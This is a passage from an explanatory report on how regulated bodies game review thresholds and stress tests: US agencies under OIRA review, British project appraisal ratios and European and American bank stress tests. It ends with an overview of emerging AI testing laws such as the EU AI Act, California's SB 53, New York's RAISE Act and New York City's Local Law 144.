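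Connor Raso reached a similar conclusion about guidance. He found that agencies seldom used it to avoid consulting the public on new rules, and that critics had generalised from "a few egregious examples". His finding concerns public consultation, not OIRA review, but an agency that uses guidance to avoid one usually has a good chance of avoiding the other.

Raso did find avoidance under two other American laws, which require agencies to analyse their rules' effects on small organisations and costs to state governments and businesses. Both laws let agencies opt out for a wide range of reasons. Agencies seemed to avoid the analyses when there was little risk that a court would penalise them for doing so. This supports the idea that agencies respond to the chance of detection, and that OIRA's constant presence deters them from the more obvious tactics.

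Katzen recalls that in 1993, before Clinton's order took effect, her staff checked whether many outstanding rules were close to $100m, because they were worried about inflation. Few were. Most had an impact either well below $100m or in the hundreds of millions. If agencies had routinely been trimming estimates to get under the threshold, the staff should have found a cluster just below it. The check was informal and would not have caught a $120m rule split into two of $60m, but it suggests that most agencies had little to gain from small adjustments.

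### Making a rule hard to review

An agency that can't avoid review may still be able to limit what the reviewers find. Nou, who had worked at OIRA, argued that agencies can do this by making a rule take more time and effort to review. OIRA had more than 80 staff in the 1980s and 58 in 2025, so its reviewers have limited time.

Agencies can use timing to limit OIRA's review. OIRA normally has 90 days, but many rules have a deadline set by Congress or a court, and judges have held that OIRA can't delay a rule beyond it. An agency that submits a rule 20 days before such a deadline leaves OIRA less than a quarter of the normal time. It can also send several long rules to the same reviewer at once. Nou described how agencies also add provisions they don't need so that they have something to give up in negotiations. Reviewers then spend their time and influence on removing those provisions.

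Nou thought the quality of the analysis could also shield a rule. If the underlying research is very strong, the White House needs its own experts to challenge it. A badly presented analysis can protect a rule too, because reviewers have to work out what the agency assumed before they can dispute it. One EPA official admitted that the agency had written many rules in a way meant "to obfuscate in order to get the rules through".

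The first method is hardly gaming, since the government gets better research. The second can backfire, because reviewers may take a confusing analysis as a sign of a bad rule and look harder. Mendelson and Wiener added that a confusing analysis makes it harder to win outside allies. They also thought late submission was risky, because OIRA can hold up the agency's other rules in return.

Nou called the existing evidence "decidedly mixed". Her theory predicts that agencies will do more to shield their rules from review when they expect the president to disagree with them. One study of 1981 to 2009 found that submissions of economically significant rules rose by about half in the last months of a presidency. This fits the theory, since an agency that expects a less friendly president has reason to put its largest rules through full review before the current one leaves. However, outgoing presidents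 also want to finish their own programmes, and would press agencies to submit rules even if no agency had ever tried to avoid review.

### The American rules since 2023

Inflation had been lowering the threshold in real terms for decades. An impact of $100m in 2013 was equivalent to only $39m in 1981 prices. In 2023 President Biden raised the threshold to $200m and ordered officials to update it every three years. Graham and Noe, who both worked at OIRA under George W. Bush, objected that nobody had shown that analyses of rules with impacts between $100m and $200m cost more than they were worth. Simple arithmetic supports their objection, because a $2m analysis pays for itself if it improves a rule with a $150m impact by a little over 1 per cent.

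President Trump has since repealed most of Biden's changes, and Clark's guidance of April 2025 uses the $100m threshold again. The two threshold changes could help researchers detect understatement. If agencies lower their estimates to stay below the threshold, a cluster just below $100m should have moved to just below $200m in 2023 and back again in 2025. But the higher threshold lasted less than two years, so there may be too few rules to tell.

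The 2025 changes also closed some of the ways round the review, at least on paper. Independent agencies, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, must now submit their rules to OIRA for the first time. The Federal Reserve has to submit its rules on banks but not its decisions on monetary policy. Clark's guidance counts most guidance documents as regulatory actions, wherever an agency publishes them. It still exempts decisions in individual cases, which are among the harder things for OIRA to monitor.

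The guidance on discounting changed as well. Discounting reduces the value of future benefits, and the choice of rate can decide whether a rule looks worthwhile. Biden's officials had adopted a main rate of 2 per cent, but Clark required agencies to show results at both 3 and 7 per cent. A benefit of $100m in 30 years' time is worth $55m today at 2 per cent, $41m at 3 per cent and $13m at 7 per cent. Because agencies must show results at both rates, they can't choose the one that suits them, but the government can still change the results of every analysis at once by changing the rates.

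Even a careful analysis may not affect the outcome. Congress can cancel a recent regulation by passing a resolution that the president signs, and by 4 February 2026 Trump had signed 22 such resolutions in his second term. Graham and Noe noted that cost-benefit analysis has no formal role in this process, so Congress can cancel a rule whose benefits exceed its costs. It also can't use such a resolution to amend a rule to reduce its costs.

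### Britain's pass mark

In Britain, the most important figure was the benefit-cost ratio. The Treasury set no general minimum, but the Department for Transport used the ratio to sort schemes into value-for-money categories: poor (below 1), low (1 to 1.5), medium (1.5 to 2), high (2 to 4) and very high (above 4). In the 2000s the department told promoters that it expected to fund most high-value schemes and very few low-value ones. Officials could also consider effects that had no price, but a ratio of 2 came to work much like a pass mark.

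Counting carbon damage as a cost rather than subtracting it from the benefits can change the category of a scheme near a boundary. A road with benefits of £220m, costs of £100m and carbon damage of £15m has a ratio of 1.91, or medium value, if the damage counts as a cost. If the promoter subtracts the damage from the benefits, the ratio is 2.05, or high value.

The Treasury reviewed the Green Book in 2020, after complaints that its methods steered money towards London and the south-east. The review found that officials relied too heavily on the benefit-cost ratio, and that many people preparing business cases believed a high ratio mattered most for winning approval. Many business cases also failed to explain clearly what the project was meant to achieve. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of rewarding one task among several predicts this result. Promoters put their effort into the ratio and neglected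 the parts of the case that nobody could score. The Treasury responded by telling appraisers to reject options that did not meet a project's objectives, however high their ratios.

A second review, in 2025, found that decision-makers were still giving the ratio too much weight. It also found the guidance too long and complicated, but it did not conclude that the method was biased against particular regions. The government promised to shorten the manual, introduce a way to appraise related projects in the same place together, and publish business cases for major projects.

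The new edition of the Green Book, published in February 2026, rejects fixed thresholds and also tells officials not to rank unlike projects by their ratios. One reason is that analysts can price most of the benefits of some projects but few of the benefits of others. A bypass mainly saves travel time, which has a standard value, while much of the value of a new museum may have no credible price. If the bypass has a ratio of 2.4 and the museum 1.3, the gap may reflect how much of each project's benefits the analysts could price.

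Ratios also don't reflect a project's size. A £10m road junction with a ratio of 3 produces a net gain of £20m, while a £100m flood barrier with a ratio of 2 produces £100m. But if the government has only £100m to spend and could build ten such junctions, they would produce £200m, twice as much as the barrier. Ranking by ratio works well when the projects are alike, the budget is fixed and the analysts have priced most of what matters.

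### Did promoters adjust their ratios?

There is no good evidence that British promoters systematically adjusted benefit-cost ratios to clear a threshold. They had a motive and, as the road example shows, the means. Flyvbjerg's interviews and Mott MacDonald's review both describe promoters tailoring their work to win approval, but neither examined ratios. The Treasury's criticism in 2020 and 2025 was about how much weight people gave the ratio, not whether promoters had falsified it.

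The obvious test is to look for a cluster of ratios just above 1.5 or 2, with a gap just below. It would have to include rejected proposals, because few approved schemes would have ratios below 2 even if every promoter had been honest.

The 2026 edition provides a second test. If promoters had been aiming at 2, the cluster should gradually disappear once they believe that 2 no longer matters. If it remains, either 2 is still the pass mark in practice or the cluster had some other cause.

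### Judgement in place of a number

Dropping the pass mark removes a reason to adjust the benefit-cost ratio, but promoters may put their effort into the narrative case for a scheme instead. The promoter of a scheme with a ratio of 1.2 can now argue that it will transform the town, and officials can't check that claim as easily as a traffic forecast. There is reason for concern in Britain, where planners quoted by Flyvbjerg had understated costs because elected politicians wanted their schemes to go ahead.

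American supporters of cost-benefit analysis make a similar argument. Graham and Noe argued that agencies with a single mission can develop "tunnel vision", and that weighing all costs and benefits corrects for it. Mendelson and Wiener observed that an agency might resist review because it wants to favour an industry or a campaign group, which is harder to justify when the agency has to show that society as a whole gains.

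Clinton's order of 1993 suggests that judgement can make a procedure harder to game. According to Katzen, the drafters deliberately let OIRA review a rule on grounds other than cost. An agency that splits a $150m rule in two can predict that each half will fall below the $100m threshold, but it can't predict whether OIRA will find both halves novel and review them anyway. But Clinton also kept the threshold, and he gave the discretion to an office that doesn't write the rules. In Britain, some of the people who now have to exercise judgement work for the departments that want the projects, or for ministers who have already announced them.

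The 2026 edition still requires appraisers to calculate a ratio, which limits the risk. A minister who approves a scheme with a ratio of 0.8 will have to explain why. How much this helps depends on whether anyone outside the government can see the figure.

### What the records leave out

American records have improved in one important respect. According to Clark, the public log now shows both the label an agency requested for a rule and the label OIRA gave it. Researchers could use this comparison, which the Harvard note needed, to see whether agencies request labels that are too low more often than labels that are too high. OIRA will also release the draft the agency first submitted, on request, once the rule is public.

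Most of the documents that officials exchange during a review remain confidential. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, found marked-up drafts of some rules but couldn't tell which changes came from OIRA and which from the agency. The log also covers only rules that OIRA reviewed. If an agency persuades OIRA that a $130m rule will cost $90m, and the rule raises no other issues, it never appears in the log. To find such a rule, someone would have to measure its actual cost years later.

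Publishing business cases will help in Britain, because outsiders will be able to compare a project's benefit-cost ratio with its results. But a published case shows only the final version. If a consultant tried four traffic models and the promoter kept the one that gave a ratio of 2.05, the published case won't include the other three.

The benefits of a mandate are almost as hard to see. Some American agencies have told congressional researchers that they leave out certain provisions because they expect OIRA to object. If those provisions were wasteful, the prospect of review saved money, but they may have been worth having. Neither the log nor a count of published rules shows whether an agency dropped a bad idea, dropped a good one, or carried it out through a legal settlement.

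## Bank stress tests

Banks leave better records than regulators or railway promoters. They report their balance sheets every quarter, and European authorities publish the detailed loss forecasts behind each stress test, so researchers can check whether a bank's balance sheet changes just before a test and whether its forecasting methods change when the test scenario changes.

### From a scenario to a capital ratio

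Supervisors begin by describing a severe recession, with figures for economic growth, unemployment, house prices and other variables over the next two or three years. Statistical models turn these figures into loss rates for each type of loan. Multiplying the loss rates by the amounts lent gives the bank's losses, which reduce its capital. The main result is

capital ratio after stress = (starting capital + income − losses) ÷ risk-weighted assets.

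Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, counted in proportion to how risky the rules consider them.

Suppose a bank has €60bn of mortgages with a risk weight of 30 per cent and €40bn of business loans with a risk weight of 80 per cent. Its risk-weighted assets are €18bn + €32bn = €50bn. With capital of €6bn, its ratio is 12 per cent. The models predict that in the recession it will lose 1 per cent of its mortgages and 6 per cent of its business loans over three years, or €3bn in total, and earn €1.2bn before those losses. Its capital would fall to €4.2bn and its ratio to 8.4 per cent, a drop of 3.6 percentage points. Real tests also include trading losses, taxes and changes in risk weights, but the size of the drop is realistic. When the ECB (2025) simulated the adverse scenario from that year's European test, the banking system's ratio fell by 3.5 percentage points.

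A bank can improve its stress test result without becoming safer. It can use a model that predicts smaller losses, or shrink its risk-weighted assets for a few weeks around the date the test is based on.

| | Risk-weighted assets | Ratio before stress | Losses | Ratio after stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | €50bn | 12.0% | €3.0bn | 8.4% |
| Model predicts a 5% loss on business loans instead of 6% | €50bn | 12.0% | €2.6bn | 9.2% |
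| Bank temporarily cuts risk-weighted assets by 5% | €47.5bn | 12.6% | €3.0bn | 8.8% |

### Who runs the models

In the European Union, each bank forecasts its own losses with its own models. The European Banking Authority (EBA) sets the scenario and limits how banks may apply it. For example, banks must start from their 31 December balance sheet and assume that its size and composition stay the same for three years. Supervisors check the forecasts and can demand changes. In 2014, a bank that ended below a set capital ratio had to raise capital. Since 2016 the test has had no pass mark, but supervisors use the results when they decide how much capital each bank should hold.

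In the United States, the Federal Reserve runs its own models and applies the same parameters to every bank. Since 2020 the result has set part of each large bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio under stress plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 per cent. It is added to a basic requirement of 4.5 per cent. If the bank in the example planned dividends worth 0.4 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer would be 4.0 per cent and its total requirement 8.5 per cent. If its ratio after stress were 9.2 per cent instead, the requirement would fall to 7.7 per cent, freeing €400m of capital.

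European banks therefore have a reason to adjust their models and can do so. American banks have the same reason but mostly can't. They can still change their loans and investments to suit the Federal Reserve's models, if they can work out where those models are too generous.

### Models that changed with the scenario

Niepmann and Stebunovs, in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, looked for adjusted models in the European tests of 2014 and 2016. They could not see the banks' models, so they worked backwards from the published forecasts, which give each bank's loss rates by country, type of loan, scenario and year. For 50 banks that took part in both tests, they estimated

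log(l ÷ (1 − l)) = α + β × F,

where l is the loss rate and F summarises a country's growth, unemployment and inflation in the scenario. F is the same for every bank, while α and β differ between banks. A bank with a high β predicts that its losses will rise steeply in a recession.

Small changes in β have a large effect on predicted losses. Suppose a bank expects to lose 1 per cent of its loans a year in normal times and a recession raises F by 1.1. The predicted loss rate rises to 2.9 per cent with a β of 1, but only to 2.4 per cent with a β of 0.8. On €100bn of loans, the difference is almost €600m a year.

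Niepmann and Stebunovs estimated the models separately for each test, then combined models, scenarios and loans from different tests. They could then estimate, for example, what the banks would have lost in the 2016 scenario, with their 2016 loans, if they had kept their 2014 models. Total losses in the adverse scenario were as follows.

| | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
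| 2014 models | €254bn | €237bn |
| 2016 models | €387bn | €179bn |

In both the 2014 and 2016 tests, the models banks used that year produced lower losses than the other year's models would have. If the banks had kept their 2014 models, their losses in the 2016 test would have been about a third higher. The extra losses would have averaged 2.8 per cent of a bank's capital, and 12 per cent for the 20 banks that gained most from the changes. *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) gives figures from a different version of the estimates, in which aggregate losses would have been about 28 per cent higher and the ten banks that gained most saved an average of 15 per cent of their capital.

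A general improvement in modelling could also lower projected losses, so comparing banks is more informative. Model changes cut losses most at the banks where the new scenario and new loans would have raised them most. For each 10 per cent that the scenario and loans would have added to losses, model changes took off roughly 8 per cent. The changes brought many banks' results back towards those of 2014.

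Niepmann and Stebunovs interpret the model changes as strategic for several reasons. The banks' loans were fixed on 31 December 2015, and the scenario came out in February 2016, when a bank could still adjust its model but not its loans. Changes in the share of bad loans did not explain the model changes. The changes were also larger at banks that relied more on their own models for everyday capital rules, which had the most freedom to change them.

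Investors' reactions support the same reading. In the two days after the results came out, share prices and the cost of insuring bank debt against default both rose more at banks whose model changes had cut projected losses more. If investors had thought the loans were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. They seem instead to have expected supervisors to demand less capital, which would be good for shareholders and bad for lenders.

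The table of total losses is weaker evidence than it looks, because a statistical model usually fits the data used to estimate it better than other data, and in this kind of equation an error in β can produce very large losses under a harsher scenario. The comparison between banks has a related weakness in the version where Niepmann and Stebunovs measured model changes on the 2016 scenario. The same hypothetical figure (losses with 2014 models and 2016 loans) entered both sides with opposite signs, so an error in it would create the pattern by itself. They also measured model changes on the 2014 scenario, which avoids this problem, and the relationship was slightly stronger.

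Kok, Müller and Pancaro repeated the analysis at the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks. *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks' risk-taking* (2019) used confidential data on 85 of these banks and found the same pattern. Kok and colleagues also reported an objection by Francisco Covas, an economist at a banking lobby group, that the method ignores each bank's starting default rate. If a bank's default rate had dropped from 4 to 2 per cent between the tests, an unchanged model might predict smaller losses, and researchers using the method could mistake this for a new model. Kok and colleagues thought their controls should deal with much of this problem, but they could not rule out innocent causes of the pattern.

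It is also unclear whether the new models were worse. On average, the 2016 models predicted actual loan losses from 2013 to 2016 about as well as the 2014 models had, but according to Niepmann and Stebunovs, weaker banks' models tended to improve and stronger banks' models tended to deteriorate. They suggested that supervisors had concentrated on the weaker banks, which would have left the stronger ones more room to adjust their models. There is good evidence that models changed in the banks' favour when the scenario changed, but weaker evidence about how much of that was deliberate.

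### Window-dressing before the test

Banks can also prepare before they know the scenario. For the 2021 and 2023 European tests, the EBA published its methods in November, used balance sheets as of 31 December and released the scenario at the end of January. A bank with fewer risk-weighted assets on 31 December will do better in almost any scenario.

Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj (2025), in *Gaming the Test?*, used confidential supervisory data to look for such preparations by 79 banks in the 2021 test and 95 in the 2023 test. For each one they found a smaller bank that was not in the test but had a similar business and similar risks. They then compared how the two groups changed:

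effect = change at tested banks − change at untested banks.

If the average ratio rises from 15.0 to 15.5 per cent at tested banks and from 15.0 to 15.3 per cent at untested ones, the estimated effect of the test is 0.2 percentage points. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without a test. Barbieri and colleagues adjusted for differences in size and profitability and compared banks only within the same country, which makes the assumption more plausible.

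In the last quarter before the test, tested banks' capital ratios rose by 0.2 points relative to those of untested banks. Among the 25% of tested banks that went on to do worst, the rise was about 2 points and began two quarters before the test. The 25% that did best showed no significant change. The gains faded while the test was still under way, as one would expect if banks had raised their ratios just for the test.

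The average rise of 0.2 points is small beside a typical stress loss of 3.5 points, but banks that had done badly in the previous test raised their ratios by up to 2 points, more than half the typical loss. The banks that prepared most did worst. Some of them probably expected a bad result, since 40 to 50 per cent of the banks in the bottom quarter of one test were there again in the next. Without the preparations they would presumably have done even worse.

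The weakest banks raised their ratios mainly by cutting risk-weighted assets, by about 5 per cent, while their capital barely changed. That cut doesn't fully account for the reported increase, since it would raise the tested banks' average ratio from about 18 per cent to only 18.9 per cent, about half of the increase. Tested banks also let their liquidity coverage ratio, a measure of cash and easily sold assets, fall by about 30 per cent. The stress test mainly measures capital, so these banks resemble the teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model who neglects whatever the exam leaves out.

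The main doubt about the comparison group is that, even after matching, the typical tested bank was about 20 times as large as its counterpart. The largest banks also tend to shrink at the end of every year, because some other rules and charges depend on year-end figures. Barbieri and colleagues reported that the effect before stress tests was larger than this usual year-end shrinkage. They also found similar patterns before both tests, so a single unusual December is unlikely to explain the result. But they could not rule out some other event that affected only large banks at the same times.

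### What supervisors' checks achieved

Over several months, the ECB compares each bank's forecasts with those of similar banks and with the results of its own models. If a bank forecasts a loss rate of 2 per cent on its business loans and the ECB's model gives 3.5 per cent, the bank receives a "flag" and has to change the figure or justify it. If the gap remains in the last of the three rounds and the bank's explanation is not good enough, the bank has to adopt the supervisors' view.

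This limits how far a bank can take an adjusted model, but it did not remove the pattern in 2016. Niepmann and Stebunovs found the pattern in the final results, which already included the supervisors' corrections. When Kok and colleagues used the banks' original submissions instead, the results were largely the same. The checks may have reduced the understatement, but the banks that needed lower losses apparently still got them.

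The checks may also have changed what banks did afterwards. Kok and colleagues compared risk-weight density, which is risk-weighted assets as a share of total exposures, at 63 banks in the 2016 test and 69 smaller banks that were not in it. From 2015 to 2017, density fell by 4.2 percentage points more at the tested banks. If density fell by that much at a bank with €100bn of exposures, a density of 40 per cent and €5bn of capital, its capital ratio would rise from 12.5 to 14.0 per cent.

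Banks that received more flags than the median reduced their density by 5.6 points more than other tested banks. Those still discussing flags in the third round reduced it by another 2.5 points. The amount of capital at stake in the flags made no significant difference, which suggests that attention mattered more than the size of the corrections.

The density probably did not fall simply because banks found ways to assign lower risk weights to the same loans, since it also fell for loans whose weights come from the standard rules, where banks have much less influence. Window-dressing is also unlikely to explain the fall, because the comparison leaves out 2016 and uses two years that both ended just before a European test. If banks dressed up their balance sheets before each test, the effects should roughly cancel.

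The banks with many flags may already have been planning to reduce their risks. Kok and colleagues found no significant link between the flags and a bank's earlier risk once they accounted for its other characteristics, but supervisors may have known things that weren't in the data. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that risk fell after testing, and suggestive evidence that close questioning was part of the reason.

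American evidence points the same way. Raffi García studied publicly traded banks with assets of $10bn or more between 2011 and 2016. In *Despite industry wariness, stress tests found to strengthen banks of all sizes*, Gallagher (2020) reports García's finding that the tests reduced the share of risky investments and made it easier for banks to raise capital.

García also found that banks did not manipulate their size to escape testing. He used a regression discontinuity design, which compares banks on either side of a size limit for testing. If banks had held back growth to avoid the test, they would have clustered just below the limit, as American rules would cluster just below $100m if agencies understated their costs. But a bank has to turn away customers to stay small, which is a bigger sacrifice than an agency makes by producing a low estimate. García's result shows that banks did not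 think avoiding the test was worth that sacrifice, but it doesn't tell us whether they found easier ways to game the test once they were subject to it.

### A public test that stopped working

Supervisors might expect fewer arguments with banks if they published the official model. The United States tried this with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two private companies with a public purpose, which bought mortgages from lenders and guaranteed them for investors. A 1992 law required their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, to design a stress test covering ten years of heavy mortgage losses and large interest rate changes. After years of public comment, the regulator published the complete model as a regulation, which it began enforcing in 2002.

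Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still passing their regulator's stress test in 2008, a few months before the government took control of them. The Treasury eventually put more than $180bn into the two companies. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) identifies two main faults in the test. The regulator never updated the equations or their parameters while the rule was in force, and it assumed too mild a fall in house prices. Both faults made the test predict far too few losses.

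A fixed model can become inaccurate even if nobody tries to exploit it. Suppose a model leaves out whether lenders verified borrowers' incomes, and borrowers with unverified incomes default three times as often as the rest. If their share of new loans rises from 5 to 25 per cent, average losses rise by more than a third while the model's prediction stays the same. Because the model was part of a regulation, the regulator would have needed another public rulemaking to change it.

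The companies knew every equation in the model, so they could have worked out which mortgages it required too little capital for and bought more of them. But a rise in such mortgages wouldn't prove that they did, because banks and investment firms that weren't subject to the test were buying risky mortgages even more eagerly. The companies also had to meet a minimum based on a fixed percentage of their assets, which in the years before the crisis usually required more capital than the stress test. A company that already needs $30bn under one rule gains nothing by cutting its requirement under another from $25bn to $20bn.

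The findings of Frame, Gerardi and Willen are enough to explain the failure without any gaming. The more certain danger of publishing a model is that it becomes hard to change, and an outdated model is also easier to exploit.

### The case for secrecy

For many years the Federal Reserve described its models only in general terms. Supporters of secrecy feared that banks would use the details to lower their capital requirements without lowering their risks. Even a model that is right on average can underestimate losses if banks know where its errors lie. Suppose a model predicts that two types of loan will each lose 2 per cent in a recession, when one will actually lose 1 per cent and the other 3 per cent. A bank with €10bn of each will lose €400m, as predicted. If the bank learns the formula, it can replace the safer loans with another €10bn of the riskier ones, which pay higher interest.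 The model would still predict a loss of €400m, but the bank would lose €600m.

Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gave another reason in 2013. If banks could copy the official models, they might stop developing their own, and all the models would then miss the same risks.

There is some evidence that banks adapted to the tests even without seeing the models. Bräuning and Fillat (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity*, found that since testing began, the largest American banks had cut back on the loans that lose most under the tests, and their portfolios had become more alike. By contrast, Barbieri and colleagues found that the portfolios of tested banks in Europe became about 2 per cent less alike. One possible reason for the difference is that the Federal Reserve judges every bank by the same model, while European banks each use their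 own, but the two banking systems differ in many other ways.

Banks could learn a lot about the tests from past results. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite research by Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala showing that, for banks in both the 2013 and 2014 American tests, projected losses in one year were almost perfectly correlated with those in the other. A bank could see that some kinds of lending led to large projected losses without knowing the models' equations. Keeping the models secret probably made small errors in them harder to find, but it could not hide how they broadly worked. The same would be true of a holdout test that used very similar questions every year.

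### The banks' case for disclosure

Francisco Covas, head of research at the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, told Congress that fears of gaming were exaggerated (*Testimony of Francisco Covas*, 2024). He argued that banks can't easily rearrange their loans to suit a scenario, because loans depend on a bank's business and on what customers want. He accepted that trading positions are easier to change, but the Federal Reserve already measures them on a secret date, different each year, between 1 October and 1 March. He suggested that the Federal Reserve could also use several scenarios, look for unusual trades before the test and refuse to count certain hedges.

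Covas said that banks have no reason to exploit a model that overestimates their losses. He argued that they would exploit only errors in their favour, and that the best way to remove those is to let outside experts find them. This is a good argument for disclosure as long as the Federal Reserve corrects errors faster than banks can use them. It is less convincing for errors that overestimate losses, because a bank that faces too high a requirement on one kind of loan can move its money to another kind, as in the example of the two loans. Covas noted that banks had greatly reduced their lending to smaller businesses and home buyers in response to stress tests and other rules. He regarded this as a natural response to higher costs, which it is if the models measure the risks correctly, but if they don't, it is the response that supporters of secrecy feared.

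Secrecy also makes it harder for banks to predict their requirements, so they hold extra capital as a precaution, which may reduce lending. One large bank's buffer went from 5.6 per cent in 2020 to 2.5 per cent in 2021, 3.1 per cent in 2022 and 4.8 per cent in 2023. Covas thought that such swings often had little to do with the bank's risks. He gave the example of the pandemic, when banks' holdings of cash at the Federal Reserve grew rapidly. In the models, a bank's expenses rise with its total assets, so its predicted expenses rose too, although holding this cash costs almost nothing. Eight banks had asked the Federal Reserve to reconsider their buffers since 2020, and none had obtained a meaningful change.

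Covas also noted that the Federal Reserve consistently predicted larger loan losses than the banks did, and took this as a sign that the Federal Reserve's models were inaccurate. The European evidence suggests that the banks' forecasts may instead be too low. This problem also affects the Federal Reserve's approach, because according to Covas it relies on the banks' own models for trading losses.

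### The new American rules

The Federal Reserve announced in December 2024 that it would revise the tests, and banking groups sued it that month, seeking more openness and a say in the rules. The Fed proposed the changes in 2025 and adopted them on 30 September 2026. The board voted 6–1 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will now ask for public comment every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models.

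Shortly before the vote, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described what the reforms would make public. According to 金融界's *美联储拟公开压力测试模型与计算公式，资本缓冲改用近两次测试均值* (2026), this included the models' equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and known limitations, and the alternatives that staff had considered. This is close to the full disclosure that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had, but the Federal Reserve will have a chance to revise its models every year. If every major change leads to a long dispute with the banks, however, officials may again be tempted to leave an outdated model alone.

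Publishing a scenario for comment is risky mainly if banks see it before the date on which the Federal Reserve measures their positions. A bank that knows share prices will fall by half in the test can buy insurance against that fall and drop it afterwards. As a safeguard, the journalist 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. A hedge against only one of them would then be worth much less.

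From 2028 the buffer will depend on the average of a bank's last two results. The Federal Reserve expects this and the other changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without changing their overall level much. In Covas's example, averaging would have turned the results for 2020 to 2023 into buffers of 4.1, 2.8 and 4.0 per cent, and cut the largest yearly change from 3.1 points to about 1.3. However, averaging does little to discourage window-dressing, because a bank that improves one result by 1 point will have a buffer that is half a point lower for two years instead of 1 point lower for one.

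Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient. 鲍 reports that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, thought the Federal Reserve should stop using the tests to set requirements and instead use them to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. This would remove much of the reward for gaming the tests, but a bad result would no longer have automatic consequences.

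The final test before the new rules already had lower stakes than usual. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the largest banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since 2020, but that the Federal Reserve left their buffers unchanged while it considered the reforms. The smaller fall may mean that banks had become safer, but it may also mean that the scenario was milder, that the models had changed, that banks had learned what the test rewards or, as in Shapiro and Zeng's model, that the regulator wanted to encourage lending.

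Published equations would help banks find generous coefficients, but they would also help outsiders tell these explanations apart. Niepmann and Stebunovs had to estimate the European banks' models before they could work out what would have happened without the changes. With the Federal Reserve's equations and sufficiently detailed data on banks' loans, researchers could run last year's model on this year's scenario directly. They could also check whether banks are buying more of the loans whose losses the models underestimate.

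## AI testing laws and the first evidence on compliance

Bank supervisors write the scenario for a stress test, and in the United States they also run the models. AI testing laws mostly leave both jobs to the company. They also differ in who sees the results and what happens after a bad one.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and for systems with high-risk uses such as hiring. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, though the Act doesn't name the tests. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

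A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail to the Act. Developers that sign it agree to write a safety framework setting out the risks they will test for and how much risk they will accept. They send a report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. They also agree to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The public sees at most a summary. Most of the large Western developers signed, but xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. It can also order them to withdraw a model.

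The company that supplies a high-risk system chooses the metrics and thresholds and, in most cases, certifies the system itself. Article 72 also requires the company to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after release. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) used simulation to explore the weak points of this duty. There is no compliance to study yet because an amendment postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

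California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500m that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. With every new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and state how far outsiders took part in the assessment. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m per violation.

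New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's usual 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3m for repeated violations.

| Law | Who chooses the test | Who runs it | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result |
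|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | The developer | The developer, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the Code | The AI Office, and the public in summary at most | The developer must reduce the risk, and the Commission can order withdrawal |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The supplier | Usually the supplier | Regulators, on request | The supplier must correct or withdraw the system |
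| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer | The public, in summary | Whatever the developer's own framework says |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | The developer | The public, in summary | Whatever the developer's own framework says |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The city sets the statistic, and the employer and auditor choose the data | An independent auditor hired by the employer | The public, in summary | Nothing under this law |

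Congress may add federal rules. In December 2026, Transformer, an AI policy publication, described three proposals that would let the government evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. None of the three has become law. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release.

### A hiring law with a wide exit

Local Law 144 has the longest record of these laws. Since July 2023, it has required New York City employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the audit online, and tell applicants about the tool.

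The audit's main statistic is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city set no minimum, so an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool, though federal discrimination law still applies.

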